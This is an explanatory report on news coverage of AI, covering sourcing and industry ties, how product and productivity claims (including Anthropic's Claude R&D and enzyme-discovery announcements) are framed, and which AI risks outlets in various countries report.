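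To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare coverage of the same event, such as all the stories that different newspapers ran about one launch. Whichever way the causation runs, an article that quotes only a product's makers is likely to be favourable, so a reader has reason to look for a second article before believing it.

### The reporter's own voice

Counting quotes leaves out the journalist, who says the most in an article. For *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (2025), Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker had eleven coders record who put forward each interpretation of AI in 1,588 articles from eight quality and tabloid newspapers in Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States. The sample ends on 17 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT was released, so it doesn't show how newspapers cover generative AI.

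Journalists put forward 62.6% of the 6,841 hand-coded interpretations, business people 13.4%, scientists 11.5% and politicians 3.2%. When the researchers ran software on the same articles, politicians came first at 32.8% and journalists had 14.6%. The software counted named people who were the subject of a sentence, whether or not they were expressing a view, and it mostly missed journalists because reporters rarely name themselves in their own articles. The hand-coded figures are therefore more reliable.

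Three of the study's frames have a side for AI and a side against it. In one, AI either helps with everyday problems or does damage. In another it brings a bright future or an apocalypse. The last is about whether it helps or hurts the economy. Added together, the counts for these frames come out as follows:

| Who was speaking | Interpretations with a clear side | Share in favour of AI |
|---|---|---|
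| Business people | 672 | 85% |
| Journalists | 2,959 | 78% |
| Scientists | 505 | 77% |
| Politicians | 151 | 75% |
| Citizens, campaign groups and other non-scientists | 364 | 61% |

The ranking resembles the American one, with business people the most favourable to AI and civil society the least, but the gaps are smaller. Even the most critical group spoke more often for AI than against it. Journalists themselves were in favour 78% of the time, so these papers would have been favourable to AI in those two years even without any quotes. Adding an independent expert to an article would only partly change that.

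In Vicsek and colleagues' American sample, articles that quoted politicians were mostly about AI's drawbacks, whereas Zai and colleagues found politicians mostly in favour of AI. The studies cover different countries and also use different units of counting. Vicsek and colleagues scored the whole article in which an official appeared, while Zai and colleagues scored what the official said. If a minister praised AI's economic promise in an article about a surveillance scandal, it would count as critical in the first study and favourable in the second.

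### Hype, disappointment and the missing job losses

An article can focus on benefits without hype, and most of the 208 American articles used the language of neither hype nor disappointment. Disappointment was more common than hype. It sometimes dominated a headline or a whole article, as in a 2021 *New York Times* piece that presented Watson, IBM's once famous AI system, as a sobering lesson in "technological hype and hubris". Hype tended to fill only a sentence or two, usually linked to industry people with a stake in the product. Some speakers compared AI to electricity or fire.

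Of the three papers, *The Wall Street Journal* focused most on AI's benefits, but it used no more hype than the others and ran several articles attacking hype. Vicsek and colleagues call the mood of that year "disillusionment", in which expectations stay more positive than negative but become less extravagant. Some articles treated slow progress as good news because programmers and teachers would keep their jobs and get some help from AI.

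The subjects were correspondingly practical, and 90% of the articles concentrated on the present. The most common complaint, in 53% of articles, was that AI had shortcomings, while 57% reported something it did well (some did both). About a quarter raised problems of power and regulation, and about a quarter raised bias or inequality, with some overlap. *The New York Times* focused on technical limits, *The Washington Post* on ethics and regulation, and *The Wall Street Journal* on economic gains.

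Only five of the 208 articles mentioned mass job losses, a prominent prediction in the 2010s, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" were almost absent, and writers who used them tended to be criticising unrealistic visions. A June 2022 *Washington Post* column about whether a Google system was alive did raise a similar concern, that people might have made something they could not govern.

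The optimism in the coverage was mostly about the future, and much of it came from the people building the technology. About 41% of the articles compared the present with the future, and the vast majority of those described the future as better in at least some respects. Articles that discussed only the present were more often mainly about costs (48%) than benefits (39%). Articles that quoted only people with a stake in AI were almost four times as likely to describe a brighter future as articles that quoted only people without one.

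These findings cover one year at three prestigious newspapers, and the authors say that other American outlets may have been less critical. The findings are probably largely out of date. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025), a Virginia Tech thesis on 300 articles from the same three papers, lists work and automation among eight dominant frames. This suggests that job losses made up a larger share of coverage than the earlier five articles in 208, although the thesis's list of frames is not a count of articles about them.

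### Who speaks about generative AI

For the period after ChatGPT, the most careful count of speakers comes from Germany. Lüders and colleagues studied articles about ChatGPT and similar text generators in ten newspapers and news magazines from November 2022 to April 2024. Software picked out people's names, and a coder checked who was actually quoted and what they said. The detailed figures are in the study's preprint, *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*

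The study counted 1,247 appearances by quoted people. Business and science had nearly equal shares, at 30.07% and 29.83%, while politics accounted for about 12%. Even the two most familiar names, Elon Musk with 33 appearances and Sam Altman with 32, together made up only about 5% of the total. By contrast, the Reuters Institute found almost twice as many industry sources as academic ones in Britain in 2018.

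Lüders and colleagues also looked at what kind of knowledge the speakers had, which affects the answers a reporter gets. The coders classed somewhat more than half of the people quoted as experts. Of these, about 41% had practical expertise in developing the technology, and around four in five of that group came from AI or software companies. Only about 20% offered scientific knowledge of how the technology works. Another 25% judged its consequences, including campaigners, novelists (John Grisham appears three times) and many academics.

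Many scientists were quoted, but fewer than half of them offered expertise on how the technology works, and 92 assessed its consequences. Readers wondering whether a model could do what its maker promised would mostly have heard from people who build such models for a living. Lüders and colleagues describe this as a shortage of independent evaluations. The coders' agreement on the type of expertise fell below the 0.80 that Krippendorff recommends, so the exact percentages are tentative.

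The mix also changed with events. In the early months, ordinary users of the chatbots were quoted most often. Developers and people judging the consequences overtook them in April 2023, just after an open letter called on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The shift didn't last, but it suggests that a warning about AI can change whom reporters quote for a few weeks.

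*The New York Times* seems to rely much more on industry sources. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined its AI articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. She also found that the newspaper called industry people "AI experts" but a Berkeley professor an "outside expert", and mostly presented academics and campaigners as sceptics, whatever the substance of their claims.

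Barakat works for a firm critical of the industry's power, and she gives no sample size, so her 67% deserves less weight than the German figures. Both results may still be right. Lüders and colleagues counted only people who commented on text generators, while Barakat counted everyone quoted in AI coverage. *The New York Times* also covers many of these companies as domestic business news.

Quoting industry people also affects who seems able to act on a problem. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* placed responsibility for causing and solving the ethical problems of generative AI with society more often than with individuals. For example, an article about cheating with a chatbot might blame missing rules or a careless product as well as the student. Society-level remedies usually need governments, yet politicians are a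 small minority of the speakers in both the German and the four-country counts.

In the most recent count, *¿Quién puede hablar sobre inteligencia artificial?* (Who can speak about artificial intelligence?), Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández (2026) identified 529 personal sources in 311 articles that the Spanish newspapers *El País* and *El Mundo* published in the first half of 2025. Women made up 26.84% of the sources. This is bad, but not specific to AI coverage. Women are about a quarter of the people in the news generally, according to the Global Media Monitoring Project, which the paper cites.

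The Spanish papers were nearly balanced in tone. About 34% of articles presented AI as an engine of progress, and 30% focused on threats and risks. Only 5% explained in practical terms what AI is or how it affects daily life. Together with the American results, this suggests that the emphasis on AI's benefits before ChatGPT was not a fixed feature of AI news.

### Academics with industry ties

An article that quotes a professor alongside a company may look more balanced than it is, because the professor may also have ties to industry. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019) searched 114 news outlets for the names of the 150 most cited academic AI researchers in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. It also checked which researchers had such ties, for example a joint post at a technology company.

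About 16% of the scholars had such ties. They received 64.8% of all the news mentions but only 18.3% of the citations in other academics' papers. Across all the scholars, there was no significant relation between citations and news mentions. Ten people in each country accounted for at least 70% of the mentions, while more than half of the 300 scholars had never appeared in the news in connection with AI.

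As with invested sources, the cause could run either way. Company press offices promote the researchers who work with them, but companies also like to hire people who are already well known. One British journalist complained that "every academic in the field ends up working at DeepMind", Google's AI laboratory. The data run from 1980 to September 2019, and the pattern may have changed since. A tie to a company also does not mean that a scholar will praise its products, and the study did not score what these scholars said.

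Reporters' habits probably explain much of the concentration. A journalist on a deadline returns to someone who has given quick, clear quotes before, since a new source may produce nothing usable. One British tabloid reporter admitted to reworking quotes that other outlets had obtained, and called this "bridging the line with stealing". A scholar's words from one article can then appear in several more without anyone calling another expert.

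## How products said to help people work are reported

When companies launch AI products for the workplace, they usually give reporters a product name, a figure for the work the product does or the time it saves, and a customer who is happy to talk. A reporter can turn these into an accurate article in enhancement framing, which presents the product as helping people work, without finding out whether it helps anyone. Replacement framing presents the same kind of product as doing the work instead of the person. Companies use both framings, sometimes in the same document.

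### The parts of an enhancement story

The framing starts with the product's name. "Assistant" suggests something that takes instructions, and "copilot", Microsoft's name for its AI helpers, suggests a junior partner to the person in charge. Graves-Sandriman uses a 2012 scheme by Linström and Marais that separates rhetorical framing devices, such as word choice and metaphor, from technical ones, such as headlines, images and quotations. Newspapers can hardly avoid printing the "copilot" metaphor, even in a hostile article.

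"Augment" is harder to recognize as framing because it can come with a number. In February 2025, Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported, as an exclusive, Anthropic's finding that 57% of the use of Claude, its AI model, was "augmentation" and 43% "automation". Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the difference subtle and described it as one between fully delegating a task and "batting the ball back and forth". The 57% therefore describes how people work with Claude. If a manager goes back and forth with Claude over a report that a junior colleague used to write, that counts as augmentation, and the data include nothing about the colleague.

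In a later edition of the same index, by contrast, nearly eight in ten business interactions were automated, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because people typing into a chat window use Claude differently from companies that build it into their own software. But a headline writer could have used Anthropic's figures to support either a story about AI helping workers or one about AI replacing them.

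Press offices naturally suggest satisfied customers to reporters, and in the two Anthropic cases below and the company's claim about coding, that customer is Anthropic itself. It uses Claude to build AI, search DNA and write code, then publishes the results. R&D World, a trade publication, covered a related project, Anthropic's own drug discovery programme, and described the company as positioning itself to look like a drug developer to the pharmaceutical firms it hopes will buy Claude Science, its research product. Anthropic's staff are presumably better than most at getting Claude to work, so their results may not carry over to an insurance office.

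Many of the headlines below begin with "Anthropic says", which attributes the claim honestly, but the verb that follows largely determines how the claim is framed. Engadget put quotation marks around "leads" to show that the word was Anthropic's. KSL ran a Reuters story on the same announcement under the headline *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, without quotation marks.

A sceptical reporter would ask who did the measuring, what the results were compared with, and how long people spent checking the output. She would also look at the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and known risks, and call a customer the company hadn't suggested, ideally one that had stopped using the product.

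### Helper or replacement

*Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) is the most recent large count of these framings. Produced for CARMA, a firm that sells media measurement and advice to companies, it evaluated 6,006 articles published by 500 leading outlets in 45 markets from January to June 2026. One of the top four narratives was "AI as a trusted partner", which presents AI as a collaborator rather than a replacement. Optimistic coverage fell from 57% of the total in 2025 to 47%. Chief executives made up almost half of the commentators, and their coverage was the most positive. Job losses accounted for 13% of the objections to AI, second only to a broad category of "ethical concerns".

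CARMA's clients are the sort of people whose messages the study evaluates, and it ends with eight recommendations for them. It notes that the "trusted partner" narrative rose along with public trust in AI, and suggests that messages about collaboration may be working. However, it also reports that signals of trust in the media declined while public trust rose, which fits badly with that suggestion. The counts of articles are probably more useful than the advice. (Whether such framing changes readers' minds at all is a question for experiments.)

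Sanchis also found that the media frequently linked executives' announcements about AI with layoffs and restructuring, and that companies increasingly used AI to explain changes in their organisations. In these stories, the employer says that AI is replacing workers. It has an incentive to say so, since cutting jobs because of AI sounds better to investors than cutting them because of weak sales or overhiring. The claim may still be true, but a reporter who repeats it without checking is relying on a source that stands to gain from it.

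Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the equivalent work of 700 full-time customer service agents. The figure suited headlines because it is easy to picture, but it was an estimate of equivalent work, not a count of people who lost their jobs. In 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the pursuit of savings had lowered quality and that the company was recruiting people for customer service again.

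A reporter can easily check a claim like this by finding out whether the software was in use before the cuts and whether it does what the departed workers did. Six months later she can look at the company's job advertisements, although newsrooms seldom follow up, as Porto complained about launches.

### Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research

The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, posted on 17 September 2026. Anthropic presented its measurements as information for the public while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the industry to slow down. But a figure like this also advertises Claude, whatever the company's reason for publishing it.

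Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the method most clearly. Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude was at AL4 for 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at AL5 for none of it.

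Leading a research project usually means deciding what to investigate. At AL4 a human still sets the task, so "leads" is closer to what a contractor does for a client. A reader who knows only the headline could easily misunderstand the word.

Articles varied in whether they qualified the claim that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported that a human supervises. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* added that Anthropic was not claiming that Claude could build its successor independently. *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research*, in which the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak relayed a Washington Post report, described Claude as "directing" the work in its first sentence but said in its second paragraph that humans provide "supervision and direction".

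Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, a Bloomberg story that Business Standard carried, left out supervision. So did Eastmoney's *Anthropic称：2026年迄今 公司Claude在AI研发领域占比26%* (2026), a one-sentence Chinese news flash. It also presented a snapshot from August as a figure for the year, stating that Claude has accounted for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development so far in 2026.

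| Report | Verb for Claude's role | Mentions human supervision | Mentions that Anthropic's own models made the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell | "leads" | Yes | No |
| Mint | "leading" | Yes | No |
| Business Today | "leads" | Yes | No, but raises the general problem |
| Yeni Şafak | "directing" | Yes | No |
| Ghaffary | "drives", "leads" | No | No |
| Eastmoney | "accounts for" | No | No |

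Four of the six mentioned supervision, and none reported that Anthropic had used its own models to make the ratings, although the company had disclosed it. Business Today came closest, ending with a list of challenges Anthropic acknowledged that included the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

The omission matters because separating AL3 from AL4 means judging from a trail of messages whether the human direction was "close" or "high-level", and a small change in where the line falls could move many tasks across it. Researchers who code newspaper articles by hand check how often two coders agree, and a reporter could have asked Anthropic how often its staff agreed with its models. Nobody can tell from the 26% alone whether the models were too generous or too strict.

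Ghaffary also wrote that Claude "collaborates with staffers for about 90% of their work", in addition to leading 26%. But the 90% covers all work in which AI either collaborates or leads, so it already includes the 26%. AI therefore collaborates without leading on about 64%. Ghaffary, Mint and Business Today do not say whether the 26% is a share of tasks, hours or something else.

The four reports that mentioned supervision took it for granted. Mint also reported that about 30,000 agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 of their transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. The two monitoring figures make it reasonable to ask how many agents each employee supervises, but they don't measure supervision at AL4, because the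 monitoring is separate from the attention of the employee who set the task.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed in November. It reports what METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, learned from extensive access to the company. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, saying that the information could help other developers speed up. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A reporter who waited seven weeks for the assessment would still have had to rely partly on trust, although METR disclosed what it had to leave out.

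### The enzyme system and the Copenhagen group

On 23 September 2026, six days after the 26% figure, Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes Claude both as a collaborator and as working on its own. Anthropic wrote that it wants a way of doing biology "in which agents collaborate with humans in every step of the process", and a few lines later that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes, so the comparison suggested that the new system might also lead to something valuable.

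The search began with one broad instruction to find interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours, narrowing more than 200,000 of these enzymes to 3,500 candidates and then to 20. One agent noticed and reported a row of repeated DNA sequences next to the gene for an unusual enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. Human scientists then analysed the finding and ran the laboratory experiments. The company's preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, has not been peer reviewed.

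Much of the first-day coverage was more careful than the announcement. Reuters, in a story carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System*, wrote that Claude "helped discover" the system and noted that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme itself. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, includes the main caveat. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* noted that other scientists had not reviewed the results, and that the praise from Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, came from remarks Anthropic had released.

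Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) went further, telling Spanish-speaking readers in its headline that scientists had the system in front of them for five years without seeing it. The claim was based on a 2021 publication of a virus genome, which described the enzyme but not the repeats.

On 27 September, *The New York Times* reported that someone apparently had seen it (reprinted in *The Irish Times* as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had worked on the system for four years, had made findings that matched Anthropic's, and had been sharing its research with Claude. Anthropic denied that it had learned from his conversations.

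This undermines the Infobae headline more than the preprint, because scientists had not simply overlooked the repeats. Mestre's work was unpublished, so a thorough search of the scientific literature would not have found it, and Anthropic may still have been the first to describe the repeats publicly.

In Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN report, Mestre says he cannot show that Anthropic took his work. He says either information from his group reached the model in training, or the search involved much more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. He thinks the second explanation is more plausible, and he takes the charge that Anthropic overstated the model's autonomy more seriously than the more dramatic accusation about private chats.

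The biologist Ilya Finkelstein offered some support for that second explanation in comments to CNN. By his count, four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and its lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Such experts can contribute a great deal before an agent starts, for instance by choosing a promising family of enzymes to search. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London partly disagreed, calling it a real shift that the software had received a broad direction and then judged for itself what was interesting.

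The most useful evidence on what the agents can do came from Anthropic's own tests, which only some reports mentioned. According to Infobae's first-day article, the four most capable models spotted the repeats in at least 90% of attempts when the researchers pasted the relevant DNA into the prompt. When the models had the same data in files along with analysis tools, one model's rate fell to 32%. Two days later, Infobae's *Claude halló un sistema enzimático parecido a CRISPR* (2026) reported that Anthropic had run the whole search ten more times and none of the runs found the repeats again.

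The models are good at recognising the pattern once they read the right stretch of DNA, but they reached that stretch in only one of eleven runs. Ten failures in a row are statistically compatible with a success rate anywhere up to about one in four (at 26%, the chance of ten straight failures is about 5%). Anthropic attributed the failures to the size of the task and the different routes that agents take through the data. For a company thinking of paying for such a search, the success rate is probably more important than whether the word "autonomous" was fair.

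Corrections did not reach everyone. On 29 September, two days after the *Times* report, *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) ran in Smithsonian magazine. Its summary line called the work a major advancement because the AI had made the discovery "mostly on its own". Investors had reacted much sooner, with shares in companies developing gene-editing technology falling shortly after the announcement.

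MIT Technology Review objected to how AI companies present their systems. According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of its article, part of the problem is that the companies insist their systems make the discoveries instead of describing them as tools for scientists, like microscopes. Enhancement framing would have been more modest here. It would have credited the scientists for their work and given Mestre less to dispute.

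### Who writes the code, and whether it helps

In June 2026 Anthropic claimed in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May. Anthropic argued for publishing such figures because public tests of AI models can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, and for that "we need direct evidence from within AI companies". This is a fair point, but it also means that nobody outside the company can easily check the number.

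Headlines differed even on how much code Claude writes. The Decoder put the share at over 90%. The Next Web's headline was *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, where "its own code" could mean Claude's code or Anthropic's.

Claude's share of a team's code doesn't show whether it is helping programmers or replacing them. Suppose a team used to write 100 lines a day. If the programmers still write 100 and Claude adds 400, Claude's share is 80% and the team produces five times as much code. If the programmers now write 20 and Claude writes 80, the share is still 80%, but output hasn't changed and the company may decide it needs fewer programmers. A reporter could describe the first case as enhancement and the second as replacement. To know which is closer to what happened, the reporter would need the total amount of code before and after, and some idea of whether the extra code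 was useful.

Anthropic is also an unusual customer. According to The Next Web, Claude Code, its coding tool, accounts for 4.5% of all public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. That figure covers only one tool and public projects, so it isn't directly comparable to the 80%, but other programmers clearly don't work as Anthropic's do.

Microsoft advertised that 67%, 70% and 75% of users of Copilot, its office assistant, said they were more productive after six, ten and more than ten weeks. In June 2025 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body, concluded that the study behind the figures showed perceived productivity and did not properly support an objective claim. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis. The division cannot force a company to comply, but it applied a stricter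 test than reporters do when they print "75% more productive users" without explaining the figure. People who feel faster may well be faster, but they may instead be doing the same amount of work in a more pleasant way.

### What measurements show

Independent researchers have begun to measure changes in output, and the gains depend heavily on which output they count. In July 2026 He and colleagues reported that 802 developers produced 2.09 times the baseline number of pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for others to review, so a large useful change counts the same as a small pointless one.

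In September 2026, MIT Sloan summarised results from Demirer, Musolff and Yang in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but the number of finished versions that developers released rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. In August, the consulting firm McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 37% of firms saw any effect on their earnings before interest and taxes. That share was unchanged from a year earlier, although the proportion of large firms expanding their use of AI agents had grown from 27% to 40%.

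| Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code written by Claude, May 2026 | Over 80% | Anthropic |
| Pull requests, 802 developers | 2.09 times baseline | He and colleagues |
| Coding activity | Up by as much as 180% | Demirer, Musolff and Yang |
| Software releases | Up 30% | Demirer, Musolff and Yang |
| Downloads | No matching rise | Demirer, Musolff and Yang |
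| Firms reporting any effect on profit | 37%, unchanged in a year | McKinsey |

Companies have more control over the measures near the top of the table, which also make better headlines. Those near the bottom are closer to what customers or shareholders care about, but they take longer to reflect AI's effects and are influenced by many other things. A firm could gain a lot from AI this year and see it in its profits only in 2028, or lose the gain to competitors that use the same tools and cut their prices. McKinsey's figure relies on firms' own reports, and McKinsey sells advice about adopting AI.

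Part of the gap between activity and releases is what Amdahl's law would predict. This is a rule from computing about speeding up one part of a process. If a part that takes a share $p$ of the total time becomes $s$ times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time needed to produce a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, which corresponds to a rise of 180%. The whole process is then 1/(0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.3 times as fast, which matches the 30% rise in releases. The 36% was chosen to fit, and a rise in activity isn't quite the same as a gain in speed, so this shows only that the two results can both be right. Even if writing code took no time, the process would be only 1.56 times as fast.

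The Next Web reported, from Anthropic's June document, that code review has become the constraint there too. That is more useful to a manager than the 80% figure, because it suggests that a firm that buys a coding assistant should expect its senior programmers to spend more of their day reading code written by other people or by Claude.

### The case for the coverage

Many of these tools do help. Thirty per cent more software releases is a large gain by the standards of most workplace technology, and a newspaper that ignored it for fear of sounding like an advertisement would fail its readers. Managers deciding this quarter whether to buy an assistant can't wait for a two-year study. They want to know what is on sale and what it costs, and the seller is the obvious place to start.

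The company may also be the only possible source. Nobody outside Anthropic could have counted how much of its code Claude wrote, and if reporters refused to print such figures without independent confirmation, the public would know less about how AI companies work. Most of the reports above attributed the numbers clearly. The enzyme story also shows that a press pack doesn't determine the coverage, since reporters used a weaker verb than Anthropic's on the first day and found a scientist with a rival claim within the week.

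This defence is strongest for reporting that a product exists and what its maker claims for it. It is weaker for the claim that the product makes people more productive, because business readers need a comparison to judge that, and launch stories rarely include one. A manager choosing between two AI assistants learns little from hearing that both makers use their own product and are delighted with it. She would learn more from a before-and-after comparison at a firm like hers.

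## Which AI risks are reported, by outlet and country

Articles about workplace AI mostly describe what the products can do. Many other articles report harm that AI has done or might do, and about half of these concern its effects on society, especially the economy and politics. Far fewer mention a threat to humanity's survival. These proportions come from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which compared coverage in 27 countries.

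### Twenty-seven countries

The researchers searched GDELT, a database of online news from around the world, for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that used any of 41 AI-related terms. They kept national news outlets whose political leaning the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated. Paywalls, sign-up pages and dead links limited them to downloading 42,853 articles, about a quarter of those on their list. Of these, GPT-4o found 16,312 that reported at least one negative effect of AI, and it sorted the effects into categories.

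| Category | Share of the 16,312 articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, fake election content, unstable financial markets |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Loss of privacy, biased systems, copyright infringement |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance on AI, harm to self-image, less human contact |
| Content safety | 8.29% | Child abuse imagery, hate speech, help with making weapons |
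| Existential | 7.24% | Human extinction, loss of control over AI |
| Environmental | 1.86% | Energy and water use, mining for hardware |

The shares are of articles that reported harm, and they add up to more than 100% because an article can report several risks. Existential risk appeared in fewer than 3% of all 42,853 articles.

The existential category is narrower than long-term risk, which also includes large-scale misuse. For example, an article about a chatbot helping someone build a biological weapon would count under content safety, along with articles about sexual deepfakes.

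GPT-4o was mediocre at sorting the effects into these categories. Two of the researchers had sorted 1,060 of the effects by hand and agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.97, but the model's average F1 score against their labels was only 0.60. The team therefore reported only the six of its twelve categories in which the model found at least 70% of the effects that the two researchers had put there. Even in some of these six, only a little over 60% of the effects the model assigned to the category belonged there.

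If 100 effects truly belong to such a category, the model finds 70 of them and adds about 40 that don't belong, for a total of about 110. That total is nearly right, but more than a third of the entries are wrong. Errors of this size can't explain the gap between 51% and 7%, but they could easily have changed the order of content safety (8.29%) and existential risk (7.24%).

Societal risks were the most reported in every region, from 43.0% of articles in the Middle East to 55.6% in Africa, followed by legal and rights-related risks. The less-reported risks varied more between regions. Middle Eastern outlets covered content safety in 15.6% of articles, almost twice the global share. Existential risk was covered most in Europe and the Middle East, in 9.0% of articles, and least in Africa. In North America, home to most of the leading AI companies, the share was 6.7%, slightly below average.

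Allaham and colleagues suggest that the regions look alike partly because English-language media have the same news values and exposure to the technology industry. The sample may also make the regions look more alike than they are, because English-language newspapers in many of these countries serve a minority of readers and the sample has no articles from Latin America.

Outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as right-wing mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their risk articles, against 6.8% for left-wing outlets. Left-wing outlets mentioned environmental risk more often, at 2.4% against 0.7%. Right-wing outlets in Oceania stand out, with 23.1% of articles raising existential risk and 61.5% raising societal risk. Those percentages would match 3 and 8 articles out of 13. The researchers describe such outlets as only marginally present in Oceania, so the group may be that small, and the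 percentages are weak evidence about the region's right-wing press.

### Six countries and a different list of risks

Later in 2025 the same three researchers published *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, which used the same archive and months but only six countries. They sorted risks by the categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks into seven groups. GPT-4o did much better with these categories, reaching an F1 score of 0.90 on 300 hand-labelled examples.

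The four groups in the table varied most clearly between countries. Each figure is the share of a country's risk articles that mentioned that risk.

| Country | Articles | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | System safety and failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,983 | 37.4% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 20.1% |
| United Kingdom | 2,114 | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.9% |
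| India | 1,255 | 28.9% | 34.6% | 15.5% | 14.8% |
| Australia | 561 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 20.5% | 14.4% |
| Israel | 266 | 25.2% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 21.4% |
| South Africa | 206 | 44.7% | 32.5% | 24.3% | 18.4% |

Economic and environmental harm was the most reported AI risk in the United States and South Africa. In the other four countries, the most reported was malicious use, which covers fraud, disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons. The researchers suggest that South Africa's figure may reflect the importance of social justice there, but they don't claim expertise in each country.

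The table's figures for Israel and South Africa each come mostly from one newspaper. *The Jerusalem Post* supplied 190 of the 266 Israeli articles, and the *Daily Maverick* supplied 148 of the 206 South African ones. With only 206 articles, sampling error alone could also move South Africa's 44.7% by about seven points either way. The British and American samples are larger and more varied, so the difference between them on malicious use (38.0% against 31.1%) is more reliable.

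The two studies overlap too much for one to independently confirm the other, but comparing them shows how much the results depend on the list of risk categories. Fake election content counts as a societal risk in one and usually as malicious use in the other. Extinction has its own category in the 27-country study, but in the MIT list it falls under system safety and failures, along with chatbots that don't work well. A fifth of American risk articles are in that group, but this figure doesn't show how many were about extinction.

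### The same risk on the left and the right

The researchers also compared US outlets by political leaning. Right-wing outlets mentioned malicious use in 43.1% of their risk articles, against 36.2% for left-wing outlets, and discrimination and toxic content in 36.1%, against 24.9%. Left-wing outlets mentioned socioeconomic and environmental harm more often, in 36.7% of their risk articles against 25.7%. Both sides mentioned misinformation about equally often.

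As these figures suggest, conservative websites express more concern than progressive ones about discrimination by AI, but mostly about discrimination against conservatives. Right-wing outlets reported that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour, and that ChatGPT's training on Wikipedia might skew its answers to the left. Left-wing outlets reported on software that refused mortgages to applicants of colour, and on a facial recognition error that led police to arrest a woman who was eight months pregnant.

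Right-wing and left-wing outlets also worried about different kinds of malicious use. Right-wing outlets described a government that wanted to "make AI woke" and remove conservative ideas from the internet, while left-wing outlets described AI that spread far-right propaganda and false claims of voter fraud. Although both sides were concerned about misuse, they probably wouldn't agree on a law.

The two sides also differed on system safety, but used less political language about it. Left-wing outlets tended to write about AI failures, such as chatbot safeguards that users can easily get around, while right-wing outlets concentrated on highly capable AI that might cause mass harm, loss of control over civilisation or extinction. This fits the 27-country study, in which right-wing outlets gave slightly more coverage to existential risk, though the two samples share many articles.

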